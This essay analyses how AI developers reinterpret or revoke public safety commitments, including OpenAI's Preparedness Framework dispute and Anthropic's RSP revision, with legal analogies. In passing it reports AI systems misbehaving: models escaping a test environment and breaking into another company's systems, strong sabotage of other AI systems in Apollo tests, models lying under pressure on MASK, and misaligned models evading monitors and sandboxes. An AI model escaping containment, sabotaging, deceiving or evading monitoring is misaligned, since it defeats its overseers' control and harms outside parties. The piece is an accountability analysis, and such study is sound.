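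This approach interprets the announcement as a reasonable reader would have. Anthropic called writing the ASL-4 measures "our commitment" and gave a deadline. It referred readers to the full policy for details, but few would have expected those details to leave the safeguards out of the promise. On this reading, the announcement was itself a promise, and Anthropic had not fulfilled it when it adopted its ASL-3 protections.

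Google and Snapchat wrongly described how their products worked at the time, while Anthropic described what it intended to do. If Anthropic sincerely meant to write the safeguards, the sentence was accurate in September 2023, and the complaint would have to be that the company later failed to write them or to correct what it had told people. A dated news post is also easier to recognize as history than a help page that people consult for current instructions.

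Materiality would be another obstacle in an actual case. A business choosing a chatbot in 2023 was unlikely to care when Anthropic would write rules for a much more dangerous model. Those who did care were mostly researchers, officials and people thinking of working at Anthropic. Consumer law wasn't designed for them, but its underlying principle that a company should answer for what it tells its audience applies to them just as well.

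The best argument for Anthropic here is that the announcement itself called the commitments a "current best guess". This warning appeared in ordinary type in the same post as the promise, so it counts towards the overall impression, as a footnote in another document would not. A reasonable reader would have known that the plan for ASL-4 might change. But even with the warning, the post promised safeguards rather than tests, and the same reader could still have expected Anthropic to say so when it changed the plan.

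The two methods therefore lead to different conclusions about what Anthropic promised and what it had to do when it changed its mind in March 2025. If the policy text governs, the changelog was adequate, because it named the policy commitment Anthropic was dropping and explained why. If the announcement counts separately, the changelog covered only half of what people had heard. Anthropic would also have needed to tell them, preferably in a post as prominent as the announcement, that it no longer planned to write the ASL-4 safeguards before reaching ASL-3.

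## When a company's reading first appears after a release

Anthropic's critics could compare its ASL-4 promise with an announcement from the same day. OpenAI's critics had less evidence in February 2026, when the company released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and explained that one of its safety rules was narrower than it looked. The rule was ten months old, and OpenAI had not mentioned this limit in the post announcing the rule.

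### The rule on misaligned models

The rule is in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

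A table in the framework lists each threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards OpenAI will require. For High cybersecurity, the requirements include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and internal deployment is use by the company's own staff.

The entry doesn't mention autonomy, but the column on risk does. There, OpenAI wrote that a model could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", get around its monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments for running models) and so compromise the company's ability to track every other danger. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

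Suppose Norwick, the invented AI company, publishes a similar table. In the row for models that can break into a water utility, it writes that such a model might switch off Norwick's own alarms if it could also work unsupervised for days, and it puts "Require a second set of alarms" in the last column. Norwick then builds a model that can break into utilities but always stops after an hour. An engineer who reads only the last column will install the second set of alarms, but one who reads the whole row might decide that this model doesn't pose the danger they are for.

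OpenAI's general rule gives the second engineer some support. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk", and if that risk arises only with autonomy, a model without autonomy has no such risk to minimize. Cybersecurity is also the only category where OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for High models, and its High row is the only one that mentions autonomy, so the requirement is probably connected to autonomy.

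Two other parts of the framework support the first engineer's reading. One is a separate table of capabilities that OpenAI was still learning to measure. If a model has long-range autonomy and is High or Critical in any tracked area, the table's response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards. This already covers a model that can hack skillfully and work alone, so the cybersecurity entry adds very little on the narrow reading. A defender of that reading could answer that the second table lists only "potential" responses, and that the cybersecurity entry makes one of them firm.

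The other is Appendix C.2, which the disputed entry refers to. There OpenAI lists five claims and says it can show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model by establishing one or more of them. One claim is that the model can't act autonomously. The rest concern its values, its obedience to instructions, human and AI oversight, and limits on what it can access. If only models with long-range autonomy needed misalignment safeguards, OpenAI could hardly ever meet the requirement by showing that a model lacked that autonomy. The appendix is only illustrative, but it suggests that autonomy affects how OpenAI meets the requirement, not whether the requirement applies.

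On the broad reading, the burden of proof is on OpenAI, which must either show that a High model can't act alone for long or have another safeguard that works. On the narrow reading, OpenAI can let its staff use the model widely unless it concludes that the model has this ability.

### OpenAI's note and the Midas Project's charge

OpenAI explained its reading in *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which it published with the model on 5 February. This was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it could not rule that out because the model had passed the company's limits on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that this rating meant "activating the associated safeguards".

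Much later in the document, OpenAI noted that it had "recently realized" its wording on the misalignment safeguards was ambiguous and could suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed them for internal use. It said its "intended meaning" was that they were necessary only when a High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI took that phrase from the column on risk and used it as a condition for the safeguards. It promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions.

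The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required. It argued that the release also broke California's safety-framework law, SB 53. The group said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said the group had misinterpreted the framework, while repeating that the wording was ambiguous. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Those experts included the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework.

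OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the note before the Midas Project's accusation, when it could have said nothing. Zvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thinks OpenAI broke its framework, but he worries that the law punishes companies for making good commitments and then being honest about not meeting them.

However, the rule concerns internal use, so OpenAI needed to know what it meant before the public release. OpenAI's developer team said that staff had used early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. It isn't clear when this use became large-scale, or when OpenAI first thought the model might be High. But the company had been acting on some view of the rule for a while before readers saw the note.

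### Whether the wording was ambiguous

Zvi responded to the note with "Yeah, no. This was not ambiguous." He reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into the matter further and found the company's explanations unconvincing. Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's findings, says both men concluded that the language was clear. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, agreed and thought OpenAI was calling the criterion ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it.

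These judgments all came after OpenAI had offered its reading, when anyone with a low opinion of the company would have been inclined to reject it. A reading from when the framework was new is better evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, published *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* the day the second version came out. He listed what a High rating in cybersecurity would trigger, and the last item was misalignment safeguards, which he qualified with "probably".

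In a footnote, he explained that he had had to interpret the text and that "the result is confusing". He had noticed the table of research capabilities and the appendix's claim about lack of autonomy, and he thought OpenAI might be planning misalignment safeguards for any High model that also had long-range autonomy. Elsewhere he wrote that autonomy "may be the crucial capability" for triggering these safeguards, and that the framework was unclear.

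Stein-Perlman had no wish to help OpenAI, which he called "very untrustworthy on AI safety" in the same post. So when OpenAI said in 2026 that its wording was ambiguous, it was describing a problem that this careful critic had found on the first day. Zvi and Calvin go too far in denying this.

But Stein-Perlman's best guess, at least for cybersecurity, was the broad reading, which isn't what OpenAI later said it had meant. He wrote that the new framework covered misalignment in internal use but that only cyber capabilities clearly triggered this part. He was unsure about the role of autonomy, but more about whether it might extend this part to extra models, such as one that was High in biology, than about whether it might exempt a model with strong hacking skills.

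### The launch record

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the second version, doesn't mention misalignment safeguards or internal deployment, though it would have been the natural place to look for the narrower reading. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy among the capabilities it was still researching, but didn't say that autonomy would affect which safeguards applied in cybersecurity.

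The post comes closest to saying this in a general statement that systems reaching High capability must have adequate safeguards before deployment. The statement has the same gap as the table because OpenAI again wrote of minimizing the "associated risk", although a casual reader would take it to mean that a High rating is enough to require safeguards.

The change log in OpenAI's framework has twelve entries. One introduces the safeguard guidelines for specific risks, and another introduces the research categories, with long-range autonomy listed first. None explains what triggers the misalignment safeguards, even though OpenAI had barely discussed misalignment in the first version, where Stein-Perlman found only one sentence about it.

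A company's silence about a condition is good evidence that the condition didn't exist only if the company would probably have mentioned it otherwise. That is doubtful here, because OpenAI's post summarized a 21-page document for a general audience and said that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like cybersecurity. The post was unlikely to discuss a condition on one entry in one table. The omission from the change log is even weaker evidence, because the log left out other changes. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI had weakened a promise to test specially trained versions of its models without listing the change, and Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

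Neither the announcement nor the change log contains any evidence of the intention that OpenAI's narrow reading depends on. This silence doesn't show that OpenAI invented the reading in 2026, but it does leave OpenAI without support for it. OpenAI needs that support because the broad reading follows from the safeguards column as written.

Even a casual staff post or interview from the spring of 2025 could change this, as long as it predated the model. OpenAI cited nothing of the kind in its note. A company accused of breaking the law has an obvious reason to produce such a statement if it knows of one, so this omission is slightly stronger evidence than the announcement's silence.

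OpenAI's phrase "recently realized" could mean two things. The drafters may always have had the combination in mind and not noticed that their table could suggest otherwise. Or perhaps nobody had considered a model that was a skilled hacker but couldn't work alone for long, in which case OpenAI had no intended meaning on the point in 2025 and was choosing one in 2026. Either way, as with Karnofsky's goals for the RSP, readers have only a later account as evidence.

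The framework also doesn't give OpenAI special authority to settle the matter in a system card. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision, but OpenAI wrote no such rule for unclear safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, by contrast, specified whose judgment staff should follow when the text was ambiguous. OpenAI could have used its ordinary procedure to amend the entry before widespread internal use. Critics might have objected to the weaker rule, but they could not have accused the company of reinterpreting the old one.

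### Whether the model lacked autonomy

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defense works only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and had relied on proxies, such as a test of command-line tasks. In April 2025 it had promised to invest in developing rigorous tests for such capabilities.

The system card contains evidence on both sides. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing center found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model failed the two new scenarios that depended most on evading defenses or hijacking network infrastructure. In a test by the security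 company Irregular, it also solved none of the challenges, which required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. In other tests by Irregular, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to.

OpenAI may therefore have been right about the model, but its argument treated uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence to the contrary. Zvi argues that a company that can't rule out a dangerous ability must assume the model has it. The framework doesn't state that rule explicitly, and it doesn't define a "High" level of autonomy, although Zvi's wording implies that it does. Still, OpenAI gave no reason for being cautious about one ability and not the other.

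Apollo Research, which tested the model for OpenAI, found that it did very well when told to sabotage other AI systems. Apollo noted that such results may reduce confidence in safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to do something. OpenAI's argument about autonomy depended on such an inability. But Apollo's tasks were short and sandboxed, so they are not direct evidence that the model could work alone for days.

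OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply. If it did apply, OpenAI would have needed to argue that proxy tests were enough to show a lack of autonomy, because it could not rely on its monitoring. It was checking what internal models did only afterwards, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a report on safeguards against internal risks.

That same week, Noam Brown of OpenAI criticized Anthropic for the ad hoc way it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe to release. Calvin thought the criticism was fair, and asked why it didn't apply at least as strongly to OpenAI's decision about autonomy.

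### The dispute over the "Critical" threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one unreleased, had escaped from a test environment and broken into another AI company's systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that Calvin and others thought at least one model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

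Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models crossed the threshold, but he thought this could be disputed. The framework refers to a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, and the flaws in this incident might not have been severe enough to count.

That difficulty affects only half of the definition. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person has given it only a general goal. OpenAI joined the two halves with a capitalized "OR". The second half depends on whether the strategy was novel, whether the target was well defended and how specific the models' instructions were, not on how severe the flaws were. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that OpenAI needed to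 explain how the threshold worked if the incident didn't cross it.

OpenAI did not say in July whether the models were Critical. It told Nolan that it was conducting a review and would publish what it learned. In February, by contrast, it had offered its own reading. A company that declines to interpret a rule avoids being accused of changing its meaning, but outsiders can't tell whether the company thinks it is following the rule.

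OpenAI's February reading had also become inconvenient for the company. Under that reading, misalignment safeguards are necessary when a model is both High in cybersecurity and capable of long-range autonomy, so a model that OpenAI already rated High and that had operated on its own for days seemed to need them. Johnston made this point and asked, "where are the safeguards now". His argument relied on OpenAI's own interpretation, so he didn't have to win the dispute about the table.

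On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra, which had played no part in the incident. It said it had assessed previous models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. This partly answered the critics, but OpenAI repeated its definition of Critical almost word for word without explaining why Sol didn't meet it, and it didn't name the other model involved, which was unreleased.

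OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue. Whether this satisfied the rule on halting development depends on another loose phrase. Read literally, the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate standards, which it could do before every project met them. A separate rule requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI would still have to put the standards into practice. OpenAI didn't discuss either rule in the announcement.

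### The revisions since February

OpenAI had said it would clarify the disputed entry in future versions of the framework. In May 2026 it published a new document, *Frontier Governance Framework*. This is now its official framework under California's law and also serves as a summary for European regulators. Like Anthropic, OpenAI moved its legal obligations out of the policy that had caused the argument. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

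The May document leaves the question open, although it covers both hacking and autonomy. One of its tiers for cyberattacks repeats most of the old definition of High, and its separate tiers for loss of control take account of how autonomous a model is. The section on safety mitigations promises only "appropriate" measures suited to the model and how OpenAI deploys it, and doesn't address whether a model skilled at hacking needs misalignment safeguards if it can't work alone. OpenAI wrote that its procedures apply to internal deployment "in some cases", without mentioning the old entry.

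OpenAI announced a broader change on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. That is misleading about the disputed entry, which first appeared in the 2025 version.

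In the August post, OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring every internal run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all trial-and-error training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol had tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. These rules depend on how capable a model is and what it can access, and OpenAI attached no condition about long-range autonomy.

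In practice, OpenAI had moved towards the broad reading. This isn't good evidence that the broad reading was correct in 2025, because OpenAI presented the monitoring as a new response to greater dangers. Companies often make their rules stricter, and treating every such change as an admission about the old rules would discourage them from doing so. Still, OpenAI did not explain in the post how the new rules related to the old entry, though it could have.

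By 1 September OpenAI had gathered more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* it designated the model Critical in cybersecurity, the first to get that rating. It was still assessing models under the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which treats research, internal deployment and release as separate stages. OpenAI now requires a review before its staff can use a model that has been in research. If that review is thorough, it matters less whether a High rating triggers the safeguards automatically.

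None of this settles what the disputed words meant. The May announcement and both August posts don't mention them. Even the explicit wording that OpenAI promised in February would be limited evidence, because a clause written after the dispute would show what OpenAI wanted the rule to be from then on. Readers could give it more weight if OpenAI also published records from 2025.

### Google's and xAI's explanations

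Google faced a similar complaint a week after GPT-5.3-Codex came out. On 12 February it released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google's framework requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

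The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

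If she is right, Google's first answer was factually wrong, whatever its framework meant. But the words she quotes are about how much better an update performs, not whether the underlying model has changed. So even if she is wrong, Google would have to argue that the gain wasn't material or that a new mode isn't an update. The first argument is hard to make when the score is more than two and a half times as high, though part of the gap may come from Deep Think spending longer on each puzzle. A comparison with the previous Deep Think would be fairer.

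Google's second answer is better because, if Google did evaluate the updated model before launch, it may have complied however the rule is read. A duty to evaluate isn't necessarily a duty to publish. Outsiders could check whether the evaluation came before launch if Google released the results with their dates. The second answer also makes the first less important, since Google apparently didn't rely on the old evaluations alone.

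xAI's case has less to do with the facts. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, the company published a full framework with a numerical limit, which is rare. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when someone pressures them to. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

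The idea behind this is sensible, since a test that uses conversations may not reveal much about a model that mostly writes software. Gallagher objects that dishonesty could be more dangerous in a coding model, because such models act on their own and people may not check each step. A deceptive coding agent could mislead its user, as a chatbot can, and also leave hidden flaws in a program. Either argument would have been a reason to write the rule differently.

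The timing counts heavily against xAI. If xAI gave its reason when it released Grok Code Fast 1, about a week after the policy, that counts as a launch-time explanation, but xAI already knew by then which reading would suit it. It must have been close to releasing the model when it published the limit, so it had an obvious chance to include an exception for coding models if it intended one. Whether a company already needed a particular answer therefore matters more than the date of its statement.

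xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but since she places it just below the limit, she presumably means the share of lies. This suggests that xAI still paid attention to the number for general models, or it may be a coincidence. It doesn't help to show that the company had meant to exempt coding models.

In Gallagher's account, neither Google nor xAI backed up its reading of its framework with statements it had made when the framework was published. Her article presents an advocacy group's case against both companies, so a fuller record might favor them more. But a company that wants people to accept its explanation can supply that record itself.

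### When a later explanation deserves credit

A later explanation should at least have some basis in the text. OpenAI's reading does, because the phrase about autonomy is in the same row as the disputed entry, and an independent reader had trouble with the passage on the first day. xAI's reading seems to have much less, because a numerical limit on deploying models doesn't become ambiguous when the company wants to deploy a model that exceeds it.

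A company's reading is also easier to believe when it works against the company's interests. If OpenAI had announced that its rule was stricter than people thought, and had delayed the model to comply, few would have doubted that it had always meant this. When the new reading permits a release that the old one seemed to forbid, the company needs better evidence. OpenAI admitted the ambiguity, which is a reason to trust its candor but isn't evidence of what the drafters intended.

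The company should then apply its reading even when the result is unwelcome. Norwick might explain that its second alarms are only for models that can work unsupervised for days. If its next model can do that and Norwick installs the alarms without being asked, the explanation looks more like a real rule. If Norwick instead finds another reason to leave them out, people will reasonably suspect that it chose the first reading to avoid installing them. OpenAI faced this situation in July. It strengthened its safeguards in August, but it hasn't publicly said whether its February reading already required the stronger safeguards.

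Records from before the dispute would be the best evidence. OpenAI promised in its framework to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. If minutes from 2025 show the group treating long-range autonomy as a condition for misalignment safeguards, OpenAI was probably telling the truth about its intention. If the condition first appears in documents about GPT-5.3-Codex, the critics are probably right that the company changed the rule. Until OpenAI releases such records, the broad reading is better because it fits both the safeguards column and the appendix.

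## Whether a company may disown its earlier explanations

In February 2026, OpenAI said that one of its safety rules had always been narrower than it looked, and Anthropic said it was replacing its policy. Both companies were backing away from something people thought they had promised. But the two statements need different kinds of support, because OpenAI was making a claim about the past, while Anthropic was mostly announcing a decision about the future.

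Suppose Norwick, the invented AI company, wants to drop its rule about filters and release its water-utility model with only a warning to users.

If Norwick announces that the old rule will end in June, it is changing course. It should give notice early enough for the utilities to strengthen their own defenses, along with reasons that outsiders can check. It should describe the old rule in the words people know it by. It also has to admit that the rule existed, though it needn't say that adopting it was a mistake.

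If Norwick says instead that the filters were never a condition of release, giving notice doesn't help, because the claim is about what the company meant at the time. Norwick needs evidence from that time, such as drafts or minutes, and an explanation for any statements that suggest they were a condition. If it has these, it hasn't broken a promise, but it should still explain why it let people believe otherwise.

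Norwick might also blame the public for misreading an ordinary planning document, which is the hardest position to justify. Norwick would have to show that the reading was unreasonable, given the rule and what its staff said about it, and that it tried to correct the mistake once it noticed. If its own engineers had spread that reading, Norwick would owe an admission.

A company that explains at length why it had to end a rule will struggle to claim that the rule never existed.

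### How Anthropic described the change

Anthropic mostly changed course openly. When it announced version 3.0, it gave three reasons: its tests left it unsure how dangerous its models were, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company would find it very hard to meet the old policy's requirements for more advanced models. It wrote that it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would undermine the policy's "intended spirit". It deserves credit for rejecting that option, which outsiders would have found much harder to notice than an open change.

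The announcement is weaker as notice of what Anthropic was giving up, because it never mentions pausing. Anthropic described the old arrangement as one in which, if a model passed certain capability levels, "we should introduce" stricter safeguards. Someone who read only the post would not have learned that the company had promised to stop training if those safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 itself describes the old commitment more frankly, but in 2023 Anthropic mentioned the pause in the announcement itself.

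The post also changes the history in one place. Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and later levels largely undefined and "hoped to develop them in more detail." But in 2023 it had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Calling that commitment a hope is a small denial of what the company once meant, and Anthropic offered no evidence for the new description.

Jared Kaplan came closer to denying that anything important had changed. He told TIME, in remarks that Zvi reprints, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn." That is defensible if he meant the company's aims, but it is hard to accept as a description of the pause commitment, which Anthropic removed after calling it perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

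Holden Karnofsky held Anthropic, rather than the public, responsible for the impression of a binding commitment. He also took significant personal responsibility for the revision. However, he complained that people had reacted to earlier changes as if the policy were a "sacred cow".

His admission is the most important one anyone at Anthropic made that day, but he made it in a post that he said gave his own views. Anthropic's announcement contains no such admission. It closes by saying, correctly, that the company had always planned the policy as a living document, but does not mention the impression. Williams and Freund state the fault more plainly, writing that many people took the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic "failed to correct that impression".

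### The year before the announcement

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favorable environment, and whether it had told its staff. He also asked whether Drake Thomas thought the company had met an acceptable standard of ethics and transparency.

Thomas doubted that there was a single moment of decision, but he gave some dates, which Zvi reproduces. He knew of early discussion of something like version 3.0, widely accessible to staff, "as early as January 2025". Even more staff could see drafts close to the final policy for at least three months before its release. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. Zvi says he has confirmed that the board approved it only "very recently".

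This is a fairly good answer about the staff. It doesn't explain why the public had to wait until 24 February 2026.

Anthropic continued to describe the policy in the old terms. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, opens by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 28 August, Anthropic updated a public page about how it was "meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments", which listed the RSP first under risk assessment. In December, it published a separate framework to comply with California's new law and said the RSP would remain its voluntary safety policy. On 10 February 2026, it still publicly measured Claude Opus 4.6 against the old thresholds.

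All these statements were accurate, since the old policy was in force. But an accurate statement can still mislead someone who has to decide what to do next, as in the well-known English case *With v O'Flanagan* (1936). In January 1934, a doctor selling his practice truthfully told a buyer that it earned £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed the contract in May, most of his patients had gone elsewhere. The Court of Appeal let the buyer cancel the sale because the doctor should have corrected what he had said.

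If a recruiter had once told an applicant about the pause commitment, that applicant was in a similar position to the buyer when deciding in December 2025 whether to work at Anthropic. The policy hadn't changed yet, but the company knew much more than the applicant about how long it was likely to last.

Companies need room to discuss changes in private. If every draft required a public warning, staff would stop writing them, and outsiders would hear about many ideas that came to nothing. The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was, and was sued by shareholders who had sold their shares before the merger. The court rejected the idea that talks matter to investors only once the companies have agreed on the main terms. It said that whether they matter depends on how likely the merger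 is and how important it would be. It also noted that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to speak.

By that standard, Anthropic didn't have to announce the discussions of January 2025, because the change, though important, was still far from certain. By the end of November, near-final drafts were circulating widely among staff and the change was likely. From then on, whenever Anthropic called the policy a commitment, it should at least have added that the commitment was under review. One sentence on the policy's web page would have been enough, and it wouldn't have preempted the board.

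Anthropic may have feared that early notice would bring months of criticism before it had a finished policy to defend. That fear is understandable, but criticism at that stage might also have influenced the policy. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation had been known for some time by February 2026. If so, Anthropic could have told people much sooner that one of the conditions it had hoped for wasn't coming about.

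The company also had an older and simpler duty, whether or not it planned to revise the policy. If its leaders knew in 2023 or 2025 that people took the commitment to be firmer than the leaders did, they should have said so. Paley's rule would hold them to the meaning they believed people had accepted. Thomas recalls being fairly open about his view that a unilateral pause was unlikely, which is welcome, but an employee's conversations reach few of the people who read the policy.

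### Announcing a change before the commitment applies

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused when its safeguards fell behind, losing ground to its competitors. It could have kept the commitment and used the competitor clause to go ahead anyway, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last option because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave promises in place that it won't keep.

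Zvi agrees about the honesty of announcing the change, writing that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later" and that a quiet change just before a release would have been especially bad. An early announcement gives people time to object, look for another job or campaign for regulation. It also removes a reason for the company to deceive itself about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

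But a promise to do something difficult is valuable because it will still hold when the difficulty arrives. Canceling it before then removes the same protection as breaking it at that point.

In *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853), the court held that announcing in advance that you won't keep a contract is itself a breach. De la Tour hired Hochster in April 1852 as a courier for a European tour beginning on 1 June, then wrote in May that he had changed his mind. Hochster sued before June. De la Tour argued that he couldn't have broken the contract before the work was due to start, but the court ruled that Hochster could sue at once. The early notice did help Hochster, who was free to look for other work and found some starting in July.

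Unlike De la Tour, Anthropic had an amendment clause. But for someone who heard about the pause from staff and never heard about the clause, the promise was still broken, though the early announcement reduced the harm.

When Anthropic revised the policy, it was already struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the next threshold for automated research, so the revision did not come very early. Anthropic presented the revision as coming before it reached the higher levels, and no rule had yet forced it to pause. Crossing the automated research threshold would have required an affirmative case rather than a pause, and version 3.0 dropped that requirement too.

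One person quoted by Zvi noticed that defenders of the change tend to talk about consequences and critics about duties. Even if the defenders are right about the consequences, Anthropic owes people at least an official version of what Karnofsky and Thomas wrote as individuals.

Zvi expects competition to be a nearly universal excuse from now on. He also promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The halt to general releases that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November could qualify if it lasts.

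### When a state may take back its word

International law has a more developed answer to the question of when someone can withdraw a public promise. In 2006, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted ten guiding principles on declarations by which states bind themselves. They build on the *Nuclear Tests* judgment about France. The last principle is that a state cannot revoke such a declaration arbitrarily. To judge whether a revocation is arbitrary, one should consider:

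- any specific terms in the declaration about revoking it;
- how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it;
- how far there has been a fundamental change in the circumstances.

In Nicaragua's case against the United States (1984), the International Court of Justice showed how much a declaration's own terms can matter. In 1946, the United States had accepted the court's authority to hear certain disputes and promised six months' notice before ending that acceptance. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued, it announced that disputes with Central American states were no longer covered, with immediate effect. The court held the United States to the six months' notice it had promised.

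There is no sign that Anthropic skipped any of the steps its policy set for amendments, which counts in its favor. Its prediction that most changes would be incremental constrains it less than a notice period would.

There is still little evidence that people relied on the pause commitment. If people identified specific decisions they had based on it, their reliance would weigh more heavily against Anthropic.

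Changed circumstances help the company less than one might expect. The commission's commentary ties this consideration to the strict rule for treaties, which requires that the parties did not foresee the change, that the original circumstances were an essential basis for the agreement, and that the change radically transforms what remains to be done. Karnofsky observes that strong regulation looked close to its most likely in 2023, so people reasonably expected more of it by 2026. Competition was easier to foresee. METR discussed careless rivals in 2023, and Anthropic wrote a clause about them in 2024. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies "once they become inconvenient", because their investors would not tolerate the cost.

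The revocation seems not to have been arbitrary, mainly because Anthropic had reserved the power to amend the policy and used it openly. The principles cover only states, so they apply to a company only by analogy. A company that uses the analogy has to accept that it made a commitment, since otherwise it would have nothing to revoke.

### Changing the rules for people who already relied on them

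In *Gateway Learning* (2004), years before the Google and Snapchat cases, the FTC brought a case against a company that had changed its published promises. Gateway sold Hooked on Phonics, a children's reading program. Its privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003, it began renting out that information, including the age ranges and genders of customers' children. In June, it rewrote the policy to allow this and kept renting out information it had collected under the old promise.

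Besides objecting to the two months in which Gateway had broken its policy, the commission alleged that Gateway had acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information it had already collected, and had deceived customers by failing to notify them of the change as it had promised. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gateway settled without admitting a violation. It agreed not to apply material changes retroactively without customers' consent, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned.

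Under this approach, a company can promise new customers whatever it likes, but its old promise still applies to anything the company obtained by making it. Each of Gateway's customer records had a date, so the company could easily have identified the old ones and kept them out of the rentals.

Anthropic's revision was forward-looking in one important respect, because the company kept its ASL-3 protections for the models they already covered. It didn't release a model in breach of the old policy and then rewrite the policy to excuse the release.

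Anthropic's gains from the old promise are harder to separate out, because recruits and goodwill don't come in dated records that the company could set aside. An employee who joined in 2024 because of the pause commitment can leave, but can't take back two years of work. The FTC's remedy of asking for fresh consent is impractical here, and a company can't hand over goodwill as Gateway handed over $4,608. Candor at the time of the promise therefore matters more, because so little can be corrected later.

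### The law in December 2026

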